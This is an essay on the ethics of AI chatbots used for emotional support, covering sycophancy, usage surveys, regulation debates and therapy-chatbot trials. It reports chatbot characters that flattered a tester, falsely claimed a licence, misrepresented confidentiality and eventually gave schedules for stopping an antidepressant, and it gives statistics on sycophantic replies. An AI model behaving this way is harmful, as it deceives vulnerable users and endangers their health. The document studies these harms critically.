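# Ethical risks of AI systems that engage people's intimate mental life

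## How people use AI systems to think about their own minds

Most people use conversational AI systems to find information or to get through work, but some also use them to examine their own feelings, beliefs, memories or relationships. They may try to work out why an argument with a parent still hurts, or whether a low mood is something to worry about. They do this with products sold for the purpose and with products sold for other purposes. It can help people who have nobody to talk to, but it can also harm them. Replies may reinforce a distorted belief, a company may profit from a lonely person's dependence on its product, and the conversations leave a record of someone's inner life that other people can misuse.

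### Kinds of system

Companies sell general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many tasks, from translation to programming. Their developers did not originally design them for emotional support, as *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) points out, but people use them to cope with distress and think through personal problems. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, act as a friend, partner or character over time. According to *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), these were not built as mental health treatments either and operate without clinical oversight, yet many people confide in them and use them to cope with loneliness.

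Therapy apps have a narrower purpose. Woebot and Wysa, two of the best known, took users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. Early apps followed human-written scripts, which made them rigid but predictable. Shirvani and colleagues cite a 2021 randomised trial in which Woebot's scripted exercises significantly reduced symptoms, and they still regard scripted programs as the standard for safety.

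Researchers have also built systems specifically for self-reflection, including several guided journals. MindScape turns data collected in the background, such as sleep and location, into writing prompts; ExploreSelf generates questions as the user writes; DiaryMate encourages the user to revisit an experience from several perspectives. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that MindScape improved mood and reduced loneliness, while DiaryMate's users risked relying too heavily on the emotional language the model supplied. Self-clone chatbots imitate the user. The artist Michelle Huang, for example, gave the language model GPT-3 her childhood diaries so that she could talk with a version of her younger self. The mental health professionals and prospective users whom Shirvani and colleagues interviewed saw promise in the idea, which resembles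 older exercises such as writing a letter to oneself. But a clone built from a depressed person's messages may repeat that person's harshest judgements back to them.

A product's category does not reliably show how people use it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found a high proportion of mental health conversations among people who related to ChatGPT as a companion, although it is a general-purpose product. The term mental-health-adjacent AI covers any system that people use for emotional support or self-examination and that regulators do not treat as a medical device. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) observes that much of the harm researchers and clinicians have reported or discussed, including severe outcomes such as suicide and delusions, concerns people who used general-purpose chatbots without clinical oversight. It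 cautions that individual cases from the press and from lawsuits do not represent users in general or establish that a chatbot caused the harm. Earlier reviews mostly examined clinical tools under research conditions, and good trial results for a therapy app reveal little about how ChatGPT affects people who use it on their own.

### How a system produces a reply

Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. Software splits the conversation into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. When the user writes back, the model again receives the conversation so far, along with instructions from the operator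 that the user normally does not see.

The model's only information about the user's life comes from what the user writes and any files or data the user has connected. If a man writes that his sister has turned the family against him, the model usually has no other evidence about her. Each reply that treats his account as true becomes part of the input for the next reply, and this loop can carry a vulnerable person's beliefs further from reality. Few users are aware of this process, and Cox and colleagues cite research showing that people often don't clearly understand how chatbots produce their answers.

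A second stage of training shapes the tone of the replies. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same message and ask which is better. A separate model learns to predict those choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. This works well for politeness and clarity, but people also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the training can reward agreement where a correction would have been more useful. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update within days because its replies had become so flattering. The company later said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened an existing check on sycophancy.

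Sycophancy is more common on some subjects than on others. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sampled about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and used automatic classifiers to find those in which people sought personal guidance and to judge whether Claude pushed back where it should have. Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. On both topics, the user's own account is hard to check. Training can lower the rate. Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance as the previous version.

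Replies also vary by type of product. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) estimated how likely the general-purpose model GPT-4.1, Replika and Character.AI were to give each type of reply. When users disclosed distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI, and 30 points more likely than Replika, to offer advice or practical support. When users stated a belief, GPT-4.1 gave much less advice and explicitly agreed several times as often as usual, although it still most often asked follow-up questions.

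Saved memory extends this beyond a single conversation. The service stores notes about the user, or searches old conversations, and inserts what seems relevant into the input of a new one. The model itself does not change. If a woman mentions panic attacks in March and asks for help with a job application in June, a note about the panic attacks may be in the model's input. This spares her from explaining herself again, but it also means that a disclosure made on one bad night stays on the operator's computers and can shape later replies. Whether a chatbot remembers them seems to matter to people. In an earlier experiment that Cox and colleagues describe, participants felt less judged by a chatbot that presented itself as unable to remember them.

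### How many people do this

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, based on the same survey, reports that 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots this way, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over.

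KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults at almost the same time and found that 16% had used AI in the past year for information or advice on mental health. This question was broader than Pew's because it included looking up symptoms. Only 9% of adults had talked through personal concerns with an AI tool as they might with a companion, which is close to Pew's result. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have sought mental health advice from AI (30% against 14%).

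The practice is growing among young people. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Their earlier survey, with slightly different wording, found 13.1%. In the November survey, 42.8% of those who had asked did so at least monthly, and 91.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful. McBain and colleagues caution that flattery may explain some of that satisfaction.

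British figures look higher, partly because the survey questions cover a broader range of uses. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year, a category that includes companionship and social interaction. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports 31%, from a December 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, but this is a share of regular language model users, not of all adults.

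Higher estimates need careful interpretation. Diel and colleagues cite surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users turned to language models for mental health. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* reports a rate near 49% among people who already had mental health difficulties, and warns that robust epidemiological data do not yet exist.

Counting messages gives a much smaller proportion. According to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is still more than 47 million. Someone who sends a hundred messages about work and two about a failing marriage adds only two messages to this count.

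### ELIZA and the first objection

Concern about people confiding in chatbots is almost as old as chatbots themselves. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a program called ELIZA. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who reflected clients' statements back to them. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords and rearranged the words by fixed rules, so a remark about a mother might produce an invitation to talk about the family. People still confided in it. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

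The reaction of some psychiatrists disturbed Weizenbaum more. Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford suggested that a computer system could one day treat several hundred patients an hour. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum replied that computers should not perform some tasks even if they can. He thought that helping someone with emotional problems requires taking part in that person's experience of them, which a program cannot do. His objection did not depend on ELIZA being crude, so it also applies to today's far more fluent models.

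### Exploitation, destabilisation, observability and containment

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of a person's vulnerability for one's own gain. A company exploits a lonely customer if it designs a companion character to plead with him when he tries to log off, and then offers him a paid upgrade.

Destabilisation is a loss of psychological stability, such as a growing delusion, mania or a deepening suicidal crisis. For example, a student who has slept badly for a week might suspect that her flatmates are sending her hidden messages. If a chatbot helps her find more supposed messages, and she stops sleeping altogether, the conversation has contributed to destabilising her.

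Observability is how much of a person's mental life a system or its operator can record, infer and retrieve. For example, an operator could guess that a user is thinking of leaving his wife from his questions about rents, custody and opening a separate bank account, even if he never writes that he is.

Containment means limits on what a system may do, whom it may serve, what data it may keep and who may see that data. For example, a journal app is contained if it admits only adults, makes no diagnoses and deletes each entry after a month.

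Psychotherapists use the word "containment" differently, to mean holding a person's distress within a bounded relationship. The British psychoanalyst Wilfred Bion described how a mother takes in an infant's distress, makes sense of it and responds in a way that makes it bearable, and he thought that an analyst does something similar for a patient. Fixed sessions are part of the boundary because they let the patient raise a painful subject knowing when the hour will end and when the next one comes. Confidentiality restricts who will hear about it. In supervision, another clinician regularly reviews the therapist's work and may notice that the therapist has been drawn into the patient's way of seeing things. A duty of care also makes the therapist answerable for reasonable conduct when the patient is at risk. Chatbots have none of these protections by default. An operator can also contain its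 system without containing the user's distress, for example by blocking all talk of despair and leaving the user to cope with it alone.

### Vulnerability that nobody can see

A vulnerable user is someone whose age, illness, isolation or present crisis makes harm from a conversation more likely or more serious. These conditions can last for years or pass within days. A man who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets all year may open it on the first nights after a bereavement, using the same account and typing in much the same way. A therapist in the room would notice that he had lost weight or could not sit still, but the chatbot receives only what he chooses to write. A person who is becoming manic, for example, may write that he has never felt better.

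The people around a user may not know that he has asked a chatbot about his mental health. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it, and in the KFF poll only 42% of adults who had used AI for mental health followed up with a professional. Asking users about diagnoses when they sign up would miss many of those at risk. Finding them during the conversation means examining everyone's conversations more closely, including those of people who are in no danger.

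There are three views on how to respond to this difficulty. Supporters of clinical control think a system that functions as therapy should meet the standards of therapy and have trained professionals responsible for it. Several US states have already passed restrictions along these lines. Supporters of open access with safeguards reply that many people have no therapist, and that better-designed systems would protect them more than denying them access. A third group sees observation as the main danger and would strictly limit what anyone may record or infer about a person's mind, even for safety. These groups disagree partly about the evidence on whether chatbots cause breakdowns or attract people already close to one, whether monitoring conversations protects users, and which built-in limits work. They also make different moral judgements about when a company's profit from emotional dependence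 (reliance that is hard to reduce and displaces other support) becomes exploitation.

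## The case for keeping therapy-like AI under clinical control

California requires a state licence to practise psychology, and supporters of clinical control want a similar rule for software. One of the most prominent, Allen Frances, wants regulators to approve chatbots much as they approve medicines. He is an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University and led the work on the fourth edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual. Therapists' associations want a licensed professional to be responsible for all psychotherapy, and two consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, want companies to prove that their chatbots are safe before releasing them. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counted seven US states with bans by November 2026.

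These groups ask for different things, but their reasoning rests on much the same premises:

1. Therapy-like work can cause serious harm.
2. The people who receive it cannot judge its quality.
3. Those most at risk are least able to protect themselves.
4. No accountable person stands behind a chatbot's reply.

If these claims are true, supporters of clinical control conclude, a company should not offer therapy-like AI until it meets the standards set for clinicians or medical devices. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a similar explanation for medical licensing in 1963, arguing that society restricts who may sell treatment because patients cannot assess what they are buying.

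The case for clinical control can be made even if chatbots often do therapy well. In *Warning*, Frances (2025) describes the chatbot therapy sessions he reviewed as all good and some brilliant, and he thinks chatbots are useful for most people with everyday problems or milder disorders. He fears for the minority with psychosis, bipolar disorder, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, because a system designed to validate its users will validate dangerous ideas too. He admits that his opinions rest mostly on intuition and experience, since there had been little research.

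### The consumer groups' test

In January 2026 the two consumer groups published *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a small test of chatbot "therapists" on Character.AI, where users create characters for other people to talk to. One researcher chose the four most used general therapist characters and the most popular psychiatrist character, and had a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each. The researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their psychiatrist and with a recent change of antidepressant.

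When the researcher wondered about stopping the medication, the early replies typically recommended talking to the psychiatrist and explained the risks of stopping suddenly. In two of the five conversations, later replies supported stopping. One therapist character's replies called the decision brave only about 15 messages after urging care, and around the hundredth message they gave a schedule for cutting the dose. When the researcher mentioned that the psychiatrist thought the drug was helping, the reply included the line "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The psychiatrist character's replies stayed cautious for about ninety messages after the researcher first raised the idea, then supported it and also gave a schedule.

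All five characters flattered the researcher, and one falsely claimed to hold a licence. When asked whether they would share the conversation, all five promised to keep it confidential, although Character.AI's terms allow the company to distribute and commercialise what users submit.

The test shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. One person played one role, kept complaining about the medication, and talked to each character once, with no human therapist or general-purpose chatbot for comparison. Character.AI's rules already prohibited characters that give medical advice, so part of the failure was in enforcement. Still, the characters were widely used, with between 1.3 and 7.3 million recorded interactions each. Both characters that eventually helped the researcher stop the drug would probably have passed a safety test of twenty messages.

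### Self-help books and untrained friends

A self-help book can also do harm by recommending a useless treatment, and a friend can do harm by telling someone to throw away their tablets, yet hardly anyone would license either. Legislators who support clinical control accept this. SB 903, a California bill on AI in psychotherapy that they considered in 2026, exempted peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that do not purport to offer psychotherapy, according to a committee analysis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 903*, 2026). The possibility of harm therefore cannot justify clinical control on its own.

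Unlike a chatbot, a book gives every reader the same text, so a reviewer can read all of it, and it does not adapt to a reader who is becoming deluded. A friend does adapt advice to the listener, but the friend usually has nothing to sell and can notice that the person has not slept, or call a family member. Bad advice from one friend also reaches only a few people, while a fault in a popular chatbot may reach millions.

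Users have trouble judging any kind of therapy, because a useful session can be uncomfortable and a harmful one pleasant. The high satisfaction that McBain and colleagues found among young users is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good. Patients cannot easily judge human therapists either, but they can take a licence as evidence that someone else has checked the therapist's training. A warning label is a poor substitute for a licence. Character.AI told users in a notice to treat everything a character wrote as fiction, but the profile of one character in the test described it as a licensed therapist.

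The vulnerability of some users supports a narrower rule than the general restriction some advocates want. If Frances is right that most users benefit, restricting everyone takes something useful from many people to protect a few. Medicines regulators let shops sell some drugs freely and require a prescription for others. Frances and his co-author Ramos suggest a similarly selective approach in Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), calling for screening instruments to filter out people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or grandiose feelings, among other risks. But such screening would miss many of them, partly because people with mania or psychosis often do not recognise that they are ill. Supporters of a general restriction can answer that if operators cannot identify vulnerable users, they should make the product safe enough for them before selling it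 to anyone.

### Who answers for the reply

When a licensed therapist gives dangerous advice, the patient knows who gave it. Therapists must train for years to get a licence, and the licensing board can investigate complaints and revoke it. The patient can also sue for malpractice. Responsibility for a chatbot character's advice is more divided. A company trained the model and runs the service, a member of the public may have written the character, and no person read the reply before the user did. In a 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the American Psychological Association warned that chatbots might escape professional licensing laws because they are not human.

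SB 903's supporters wanted to close this gap by requiring a licensed professional to be responsible for psychotherapy. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, accepted AI as a tool for professionals but insisted in a statement from his office that it "cannot be the professional itself". The bill's sponsors included two therapists' associations and a health workers' union, whose members would gain from keeping a cheap competitor out. Frances openly acknowledges this pressure, calling AI an existential threat to his profession. The sponsors' interest in the outcome is a reason to check that a rule protects patients as well as incomes, but it does not make the argument wrong.

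Families have already sued several companies, and Hengesbach and Winters report that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases. In Psychiatric Times' *AI in 2025* (2025), Frances acknowledged that lawsuits and press coverage had begun to push companies towards better safeguards, although he still found the safeguards grossly inadequate. But a lawsuit starts after someone has been hurt, whereas licensing sets conditions before any patient is treated. A confidential settlement would also give other companies little idea of what the defendant should have done.

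The accountability argument is a good reason to make somebody answerable, but not necessarily a clinician. A legislature could put the duty on the company and back it with compulsory safety tests and liability for injuries. This is closer to what the consumer groups recommend. Hengesbach and Winters want the law to treat a chatbot like any other consumer product, so that its maker is liable just as the maker of a dangerous stove would be.

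### What a company owes when its product does the persuading

Unlike most products, a chatbot can persuade people with words, and American courts have been reluctant to treat words as defective products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had become severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. If a chatbot resembles a book, its maker might claim similar protection.

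In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), the philosophers Voinea, Register and colleagues explain why the comparison fails morally, whatever courts decide. They start from the fact that a chatbot's persuasive power comes from the product itself, which produces new words in response to each user. They compare chatbots with novels and video games, and argue that people treat a chatbot much as they treat a character in a novel, pretending that someone is there and feeling real emotion, usually without being deceived. They then apply an ordinary standard of care, which holds makers responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could foresee and take steps to prevent.

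Goethe meets this standard easily. After he published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported a rise in suicides among young men who identified with its hero, but he could neither observe his readers nor change the copies they already owned. A chatbot company, by contrast, sets the system's initial personality, can look for harmful patterns across conversations, and can change the system for every user after release. For example, Replika's developer reduced erotic role-play after its chatbots had sexually harassed users.

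Design adds to the company's responsibility. Voinea and colleagues point to interfaces that look like messaging apps, memory of earlier conversations, and messages telling users that the chatbot missed them. These features weaken the boundary between the fiction and the user's life, and the company chose them, even though nobody there chose the specific sentence that caused the harm. The advocacy group Public Citizen makes a related point in *Chatbots Are Not People*, that a company can remove any human-like feature it can add.

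The comparison with fiction fits a companion character better than a general-purpose chatbot, since a woman who asks ChatGPT whether to leave her husband is not obviously pretending. The argument doesn't depend on this comparison, however, because the company can still foresee some effects of the chatbot's advice and change how it responds. A harder problem is that part of the company's responsibility depends on its ability to monitor users. A company that deleted every conversation unread would foresee less and might therefore seem less responsible. Voinea and colleagues reply that a company can foresee some risks from the design alone, such as some users becoming attached to a system built to seem affectionate. They still recommend real-time monitoring, which the critics of observation consider harmful in itself.

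Their argument implies a duty of care, which is less than a licence requirement. A company could meet it with reminders that the chatbot is artificial, limits for minors, repeated testing and outside audits. They think the company may have to restrict the product tightly or withdraw it only if grave harms keep recurring in foreseeable situations despite serious efforts.

### Therapy by label or by function

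A rule that covers only products sold as therapy would miss general-purpose chatbots. A man who writes to ChatGPT every night about his divorce is using a product that OpenAI does not advertise to him as therapy. A ban on the word "therapist" would force Character.AI to rename its therapist characters, but users could have the same conversations with a character called "wise friend". Frances notes that companies already describe many therapy bots as wellness tools, which lets them avoid the stricter privacy rules for medical devices.

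A rule based on labels may even favour the less tested product. Woebot's makers presented it as a mental health tool and studied its effects. In 2025 they closed its consumer app, which had served roughly 1.5 million people. The California committee attributes the closure partly to the difficulty of getting marketing authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and partly to competition from language models such as ChatGPT. Those competitors made no medical claims and needed no authorisation.

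Supporters of clinical control can reply that the law should regulate systems by what they do. Someone who treats patients without a licence is still breaking the law if they call themselves a "coach". Likewise, a schedule for coming off an antidepressant is medical advice whether it comes from a character named Psychiatrist or one named Dragon. Regulators could define other functions the same way, such as diagnosing a disorder, assessing the risk of suicide or conducting a course of treatment.

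SB 903 defines psychotherapy services as those provided to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder, a definition that gets harder to apply as the conversation becomes more ordinary. Whether a conversation about hopelessness treats a disorder depends partly on whether the user has one, which the operator may not know. Extending the definition to anything that improves a person's mental health could cover diaries, meditation apps and much friendly talk. Enforcing a rule based on what general-purpose chatbots do would also require someone to examine what people confide in them.

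The drafting of SB 903 shows how easily such a rule can restrict the wrong things. One version restricted the "use of artificial intelligence" but defined that phrase as administrative and supporting tasks. The committee pointed out that this implied no restriction on handing therapy over to AI entirely, and the bill's author agreed to a correction. California's hospital and medical associations objected that existing licensing law already prohibited psychotherapy by AI, and that the bill would also restrict tools that direct patients to suitable care. The legislature passed the bill almost unanimously, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, as LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records.

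### Evidence that would change this view

Frances and Ramos take their standard of proof from drug regulation. A manufacturer must test a new drug in the laboratory and in randomised trials, submit the results to expert review, and watch for problems after the drug goes on sale. Chatbots reached the public without any of this, so Frances and Ramos describe users as "experimental subjects who have not signed informed consent". The standard fits chatbots imperfectly because a company may change its model several times a year, while a drug's formula stays the same. Frances and Ramos themselves complain that approved chatbots are obsolete by the time the FDA certifies them.

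Trials have found that some purpose-built therapy chatbots reduce symptoms, mostly in people with mild or moderate problems. To persuade someone who shares Frances's fears, researchers would have to include people with psychosis, bipolar disorder or recent suicidal crises in their trials, and count those who got worse as carefully as those who improved. Independent testers would have to show that safeguards still work after several hundred messages, since the consumer groups' researcher saw them fail late in a conversation. Companies would also have to report serious incidents together with the number of people using the product, because without that number no one can tell how common the harm is.

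The results would also need a realistic comparison, because for many people the alternative to a chatbot is a long wait or no help at all. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. If people with severe illness did no worse with a chatbot than while waiting for a therapist, the case for keeping it from them would be much weaker. Even then, someone would have to accept legal responsibility for the chatbot's replies.

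Researchers could also use the state bans as a test, by comparing the number of psychiatric emergencies in those seven states with the number in similar states that have no ban. A clear fall would support clinical control, and a rise would suggest that people had lost something they needed. No change would be harder to interpret, because residents may have taken the same problems to a general-purpose chatbot.

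## The case for open access with safeguards

Those who would keep chatbots open to the public include AI developers, some clinicians and many users. Their main objection to clinical control is that people who lose access to a chatbot do not get a therapist instead. The safeguards they favour include age limits, better training, tests before release and referrals to crisis services. In a September 2025 post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed stricter rules for teenagers but wrote that the company wants to "treat our adult users like adults".

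### Too few therapists

Nicholas Jacobson, a psychiatry researcher at Dartmouth College, leads the laboratory that developed the therapy chatbot Therabot. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), he estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get even minimally adequate treatment, and 8% in poorer ones. Many people with serious symptoms never look for professional help, often because they want to handle the problem themselves. A chatbot already on their phone might reach these people when training more therapists would not.

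A shortage of care does not prove that chatbots can fill the gap. Researchers in London tested whether the therapy app Wysa could help patients waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service. According to *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, only 99 of the 625 patients they invited agreed to take part. The researchers randomised 76 of them and lost contact with 30. Over 12 weeks, average depression scores changed by about 2.6 points both with and without Wysa. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit. Some patients also lost interest because of Wysa's limits in conversation, which might be less of a problem with a current language model.

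### Things people would rather not tell a person

Some people have someone to talk to but don't want to confide in them. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer worried less about being judged and were more willing to show sadness than people who believed a human was listening. Confiding in a professional can also have consequences. A pilot who reports depression to a doctor, for example, may lose permission to fly for months. A chatbot conversation also leaves a record, but not in the pilot's medical file.

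Others keep quiet to avoid burdening their friends and family. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot support among people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, takes its title from this worry. In the Reddit discussions that *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* examines, users valued a listener they owed nothing, and some used the chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation before having it with someone. A chatbot may also replace other company for a while. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) cites a study in which AI companions relieved loneliness as effectively as talking to people did.

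### Adult choice, and where people go if refused

The argument from autonomy goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict adults to prevent harm to others, but not merely for their own good. On this view, a woman who wants to talk through her divorce with ChatGPT needs nobody's permission, even if a psychologist would help her more.

Mill made an exception for children, however, and he thought anyone might pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall. If there was time, a warning should normally be enough, unless the person was delirious or too agitated to think. Someone who is becoming manic or deluded is in much the same position, so the argument from autonomy is weakest for the users Frances worries about most. The argument also assumes that people know what they are choosing,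 and many users are unaware of sycophancy. Defenders of open access can accept both points and still prefer clear information and protection during a crisis to a rule that restricts everyone.

Supporters of open access also argue that refusing people will send some of them to worse systems. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate comes from OpenAI's own classifiers, and no one outside the company has verified it. If ChatGPT turned these people away, some would move to a companion app with weaker protections, or to a model they can download and run themselves, where no company can intervene. But many people use ChatGPT because it is convenient, and some of them would probably stop instead of looking for a replacement. The argument depends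 on how many people would switch and how much worse their new system would be.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025), published in *NEJM AI*. The Dartmouth team built Therabot by further training a language model on therapy dialogues that experts had prepared. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave Therabot to 106 participants and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users to talk every day for four weeks, and they could continue without prompts for another four.

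The team measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, average scores had fallen by 7.93 points with Therabot and by 4.22 points on the waiting list, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Dartmouth announced a 51% average reduction in depressive symptoms, but people on the waiting list improved more than half as much without the app. The difference between the groups, about 3.7 points, is a better estimate of Therabot's effect.

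The team reported effect sizes for the other two conditions, which divide the difference between groups by the normal spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effect on anxiety was 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. The effect on weight concerns was 0.82 and then 0.63. Participants sent an average of 260 messages and rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist.

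Throughout the trial, staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted participants to correct inappropriate ones. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct its replies.

A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. The participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so some of the difference may reflect hope in one group and disappointment in the other. The daily prompts and the sense of doing something may also have helped, regardless of what Therabot wrote. About 27% of participants were receiving other treatment, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapist probably like the idea more than most.

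### Comparisons with other treatments

Few researchers have compared a generative chatbot with an active treatment. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 995 distressed university students in Israel. The researchers assigned the students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai's users improved by about two points more than either other group. They also gained more in wellbeing, but symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

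*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 977 students, apparently from the same trial, and shows how that difference in anxiety arose. Average anxiety fell by less than one point among Kai's users but rose by more than one point both in group therapy and on the waiting list. Group therapy did no better than waiting for anxiety, so it was a weak benchmark on that measure. It did help with depression, and there Kai's advantage over it was not statistically significant by the researchers' test. Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as others and improved more. Defenders can cite this as help for people with little support, but heavy use by lonely people is also what critics of emotional dependence fear.

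The trial by Kuta and colleagues is closer to everyday use because it included ordinary ChatGPT. They asked 60 adults to talk to it about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for three weeks. Another 44 used a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, and 43 received nothing. PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT, and 2.67 points more with ChatMind, than in the group that received nothing. Both differences were below the 3.3 points that researchers commonly treat as the smallest meaningful change, and neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety or wellbeing. More than a third of participants did not complete the final survey.

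Healthier people may have little to gain. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial at several institutions of a generative app designed to build resilience and a sense of belonging. The researchers found no effect on depression, anxiety or stress compared with a waiting list, and attributed this partly to the participants' good health at the start.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, mostly cover older technology. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, by Sohn, Ha and colleagues, combined 39 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.31 on depression and 0.28 on anxiety. An effect of 0.31 means the average chatbot user ended up better off than about 62% of the comparison group. The effect on depression was larger in people with a clinical condition (0.64) and close to zero in people without symptoms (0.07). Only eight trials tested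 generative systems, and their combined result was not statistically significant, possibly because there were too few of them. Sohn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found larger effects for generative chatbots than for scripted ones. They rated 35 of the 39 trials at high risk of bias, often because participants scored their own symptoms.

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, found a benefit for depression but none for anxiety across ten trials, only two of which used generative systems. A review of trials with students, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, found that chatbots did better than no treatment or a minimal one. But in two trials of MYLO, an older problem-solving program, the comparison group talked to a version of ELIZA, and MYLO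 showed no reliable advantage. Some of the benefit may come from putting a problem into words, regardless of which program replies.

### What users say they gain

Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, used language models to classify 5,126 Reddit posts, from 47 mental health communities, about using AI for emotional support or therapy. People described having someone to talk to when no one else was available, learning ways to cope with anxiety, and getting help to organise daily life with ADHD or autism. Some reported specific changes, such as better sleep. Posts about practical or reflective work tended to be more positive and to mention dependence less often than posts about companionship.

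Users rarely thought AI was better than therapy. Of the 1,280 posts that compared the two, 639 rated AI worse, 478 treated it as a complement and 163 preferred it, typically because the writer had trouble getting professional care. Slightly more than half of all the posts mentioned a risk or limitation.

These posts show what kinds of help people experience, but not how often. About 35% of the posts were positive, but that does not mean 35% of users benefit, because most users never post about it. Someone who had one mildly useful conversation has little reason to post, someone in hospital with a delusion may be unable to, and someone else may post every week. Aghakhani and Rezapour warn against treating the accounts as evidence of benefit or harm in the population.

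### From supervised trials to ordinary use

A research team supported Therabot's users, and clinicians reviewed the conversations that Kai's software flagged as risky. Kai's users could also reach a human support team around the clock, according to EurekAlert!, a site for research news releases. ChatGPT users usually have no such team. General-purpose chatbots also change often, can be used to discuss any topic, and are open to people whom trials exclude. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

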